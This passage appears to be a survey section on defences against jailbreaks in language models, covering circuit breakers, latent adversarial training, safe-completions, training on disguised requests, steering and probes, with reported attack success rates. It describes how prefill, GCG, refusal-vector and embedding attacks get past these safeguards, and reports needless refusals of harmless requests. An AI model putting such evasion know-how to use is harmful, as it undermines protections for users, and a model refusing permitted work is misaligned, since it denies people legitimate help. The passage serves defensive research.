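Circuit breakers, an earlier method, act on the states a model passes through as it writes harmful text. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, train a model so that these states no longer support a coherent harmful answer. Their training examples include harmful answers with the requests removed, so that the model enters those states without first refusing. For each harmful example, the penalty is

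max(0, cos(original state, new state))

where the original state comes from a frozen copy of the model. If the original state is (3, 4) and the new one is identical, the penalty is 1. If the new state is (4, −3), at right angles to the original, the penalty is 0. On ordinary conversations and correct refusals, a second penalty keeps the new state close to the original:

‖original state − new state‖

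Training begins with all the weight on the first penalty and ends with equal weight on both.

After training, Llama-3-8B's average rate of harmful answers across ten tests fell from 38.1% to 3.8%, and its rate for prefills fell from 84.9% to 3.3%. An attack that directly altered the model's refusal vectors succeeded 91.2% of the time before training and 8.7% afterward, which is good evidence that the protection doesn't depend on the usual refusal signal. General ability dropped by less than 1%, but the model refused 6.2% of a set of everyday user requests, up from 2.2%.

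Circuit breaker training has to cover the right kinds of harmful output. When Zou and colleagues trained on one category of harm at a time, the protection carried over best to similar categories. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) found that the original results had overestimated the method's robustness. A stronger attack on the vectors that represent the input text defeated the protected models every time. That attack requires more access than a chat user has, so the result doesn't show that typed prompts would work as well.

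Latent adversarial training instead teaches a model to refuse while something is disrupting its internal states. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, alternate between two steps. Let h be the model's states on a harmful prompt, δ a change to them, and L(h + δ, y) the training loss for answer y, which is low when the model finds y likely. The first step searches for the most damaging change of limited size:

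choose δ to minimise L(h + δ, harmful answer), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The second step adjusts the model's weights, θ, so that it refuses despite that change:

choose θ to minimise L(h + δ, refusal)

Yu and colleagues' method removes a known refusal direction during training. The search here can weaken the refusal signal, weaken the harm signal or make any other change that makes the harmful answer more likely. The model still has to refuse, without relying on any particular signal that the search can remove.

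In Llama-3-8B, combining this method with similar training on the input vectors reduced the success rates of prefills from 49% to 7% and of GCG from 20% to 1%. Ordinary refusal training alone reduced them to 14% and 4%, so it accounted for much of the improvement. The researchers also used the method to remove backdoors without knowing their triggers.

Sheshadri and colleagues still found prompts by hand that jailbroke the trained model. They reported that it answered 99.8% of benign requests, but in Coalson and Hong's later tests, models trained this way refused a far larger share of harmless prompts.

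*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes how OpenAI changed its safety training so that the model aims to be as helpful as possible while keeping its output safe, instead of deciding whether to refuse each request. The reasoning is that a harmful answer has to contain harmful content even when the user conceals their intent. The method improved safety on requests with both harmless and harmful uses, and left it about the same on openly malicious ones. It still requires the model to recognise harm in what it is writing.

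### Training on disguised requests

Another way to widen harm recognition is to include more disguised requests in safety training. But if every encoded example in the training data is harmful, for instance, the model could learn to refuse any encoded request. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) found a similar problem in ordinary safety training, where models learn to refuse harmless wording that accompanies harmful requests in the training data. The more a harmless request resembled that wording, the more often the models refused it.

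The encoded-prompt tests by Zhang and colleagues show how a higher refusal rate can be mistaken for a gain in safety. Mistral-7B refused 38% of harmful requests in plain text and 91% in look-alike characters, but its refusals of harmless requests also rose, from 1% to 63%. It couldn't read a second disguise, mathematical bold letters, and refused every request written in it.

Training can improve this without making a model refuse more overall. Tülu 3's developers included harmless examples to reduce needless refusals. Between the first and last stages of its safety training, refusals of harmless requests written in look-alike characters fell from 79% to 48%, while refusals of harmful ones fell from 99% to 94%. A test with only harmful requests would have shown the slight loss of safety but not the larger improvement.

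Training and testing on disguised requests should both include harmless requests in the same disguises. Even then, the results may not carry over to new disguises. Llama-3.1-8B refused nearly all requests written in look-alike characters, but in bold letters it refused 59% of the harmful requests and 41% of the harmless ones.

### Detecting harm and restoring refusal

A signal can detect harmful requests well and still be a poor way to restore refusal. Detection only requires the signal to differ between harmful and harmless requests, but steering the model with it works only if later parts of the model use that difference when they produce a refusal.

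Suppose that a later component responds only to the part of the state x that lies along u, a vector of length one. Adding a vector v of length one at strength α changes the component's input by

u · (x + αv) − u · x = α(u · v)

If u and v are 83 degrees apart, u · v is about 0.12, so only about 12% of the added vector reaches the component. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) found roughly this angle in Gemma 2 2B between a direction that detected hallucinations perfectly and the direction needed to control them.

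The angle alone doesn't predict whether steering will work, because later layers can turn one signal into another, as seems to happen with Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness direction. Selectivity is more often the problem with refusal. Kwon's harm direction detected harm perfectly, but adding it at every position also caused many needless refusals.

Once a detector has flagged a request, the software can return a fixed refusal, so steering is useful only if it improves on that. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) compared the two using the same detector. Attacks succeeded equally often with both. On a test where the detector made many false alarms, the needless refusal rates were 47.5% with the fixed refusal and 46.3% with steering. The steered model refused 94% of the harmless requests that the detector had flagged, so steering hardly corrected the detector's mistakes.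 Steering also worked at only one of the strengths tested. Weaker steering didn't stop the attacks, and stronger steering damaged the text.

Retraining a model to change its internal states can work better than monitoring them. Zou and colleagues compared circuit breakers with probes that checked every token of the answer and replaced the answer with a refusal if any token looked harmful. They set the probes' thresholds so that false alarms were about as common as with circuit breakers. The table gives the average success rate over five tests, one of which used plain requests.

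| Model | Original | Simple probe | Neural network probe | Circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 80.6% | 19.0% | 14.3% | 11.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 32.6% | 9.0% | 6.8% | 3.1% |

The probes prevented most of the harmful answers, but none of the attacks were designed to evade them, so an attacker who tried to might succeed more often. Developers can combine the two methods so that a probe can stop the answer if the circuit breakers fail.
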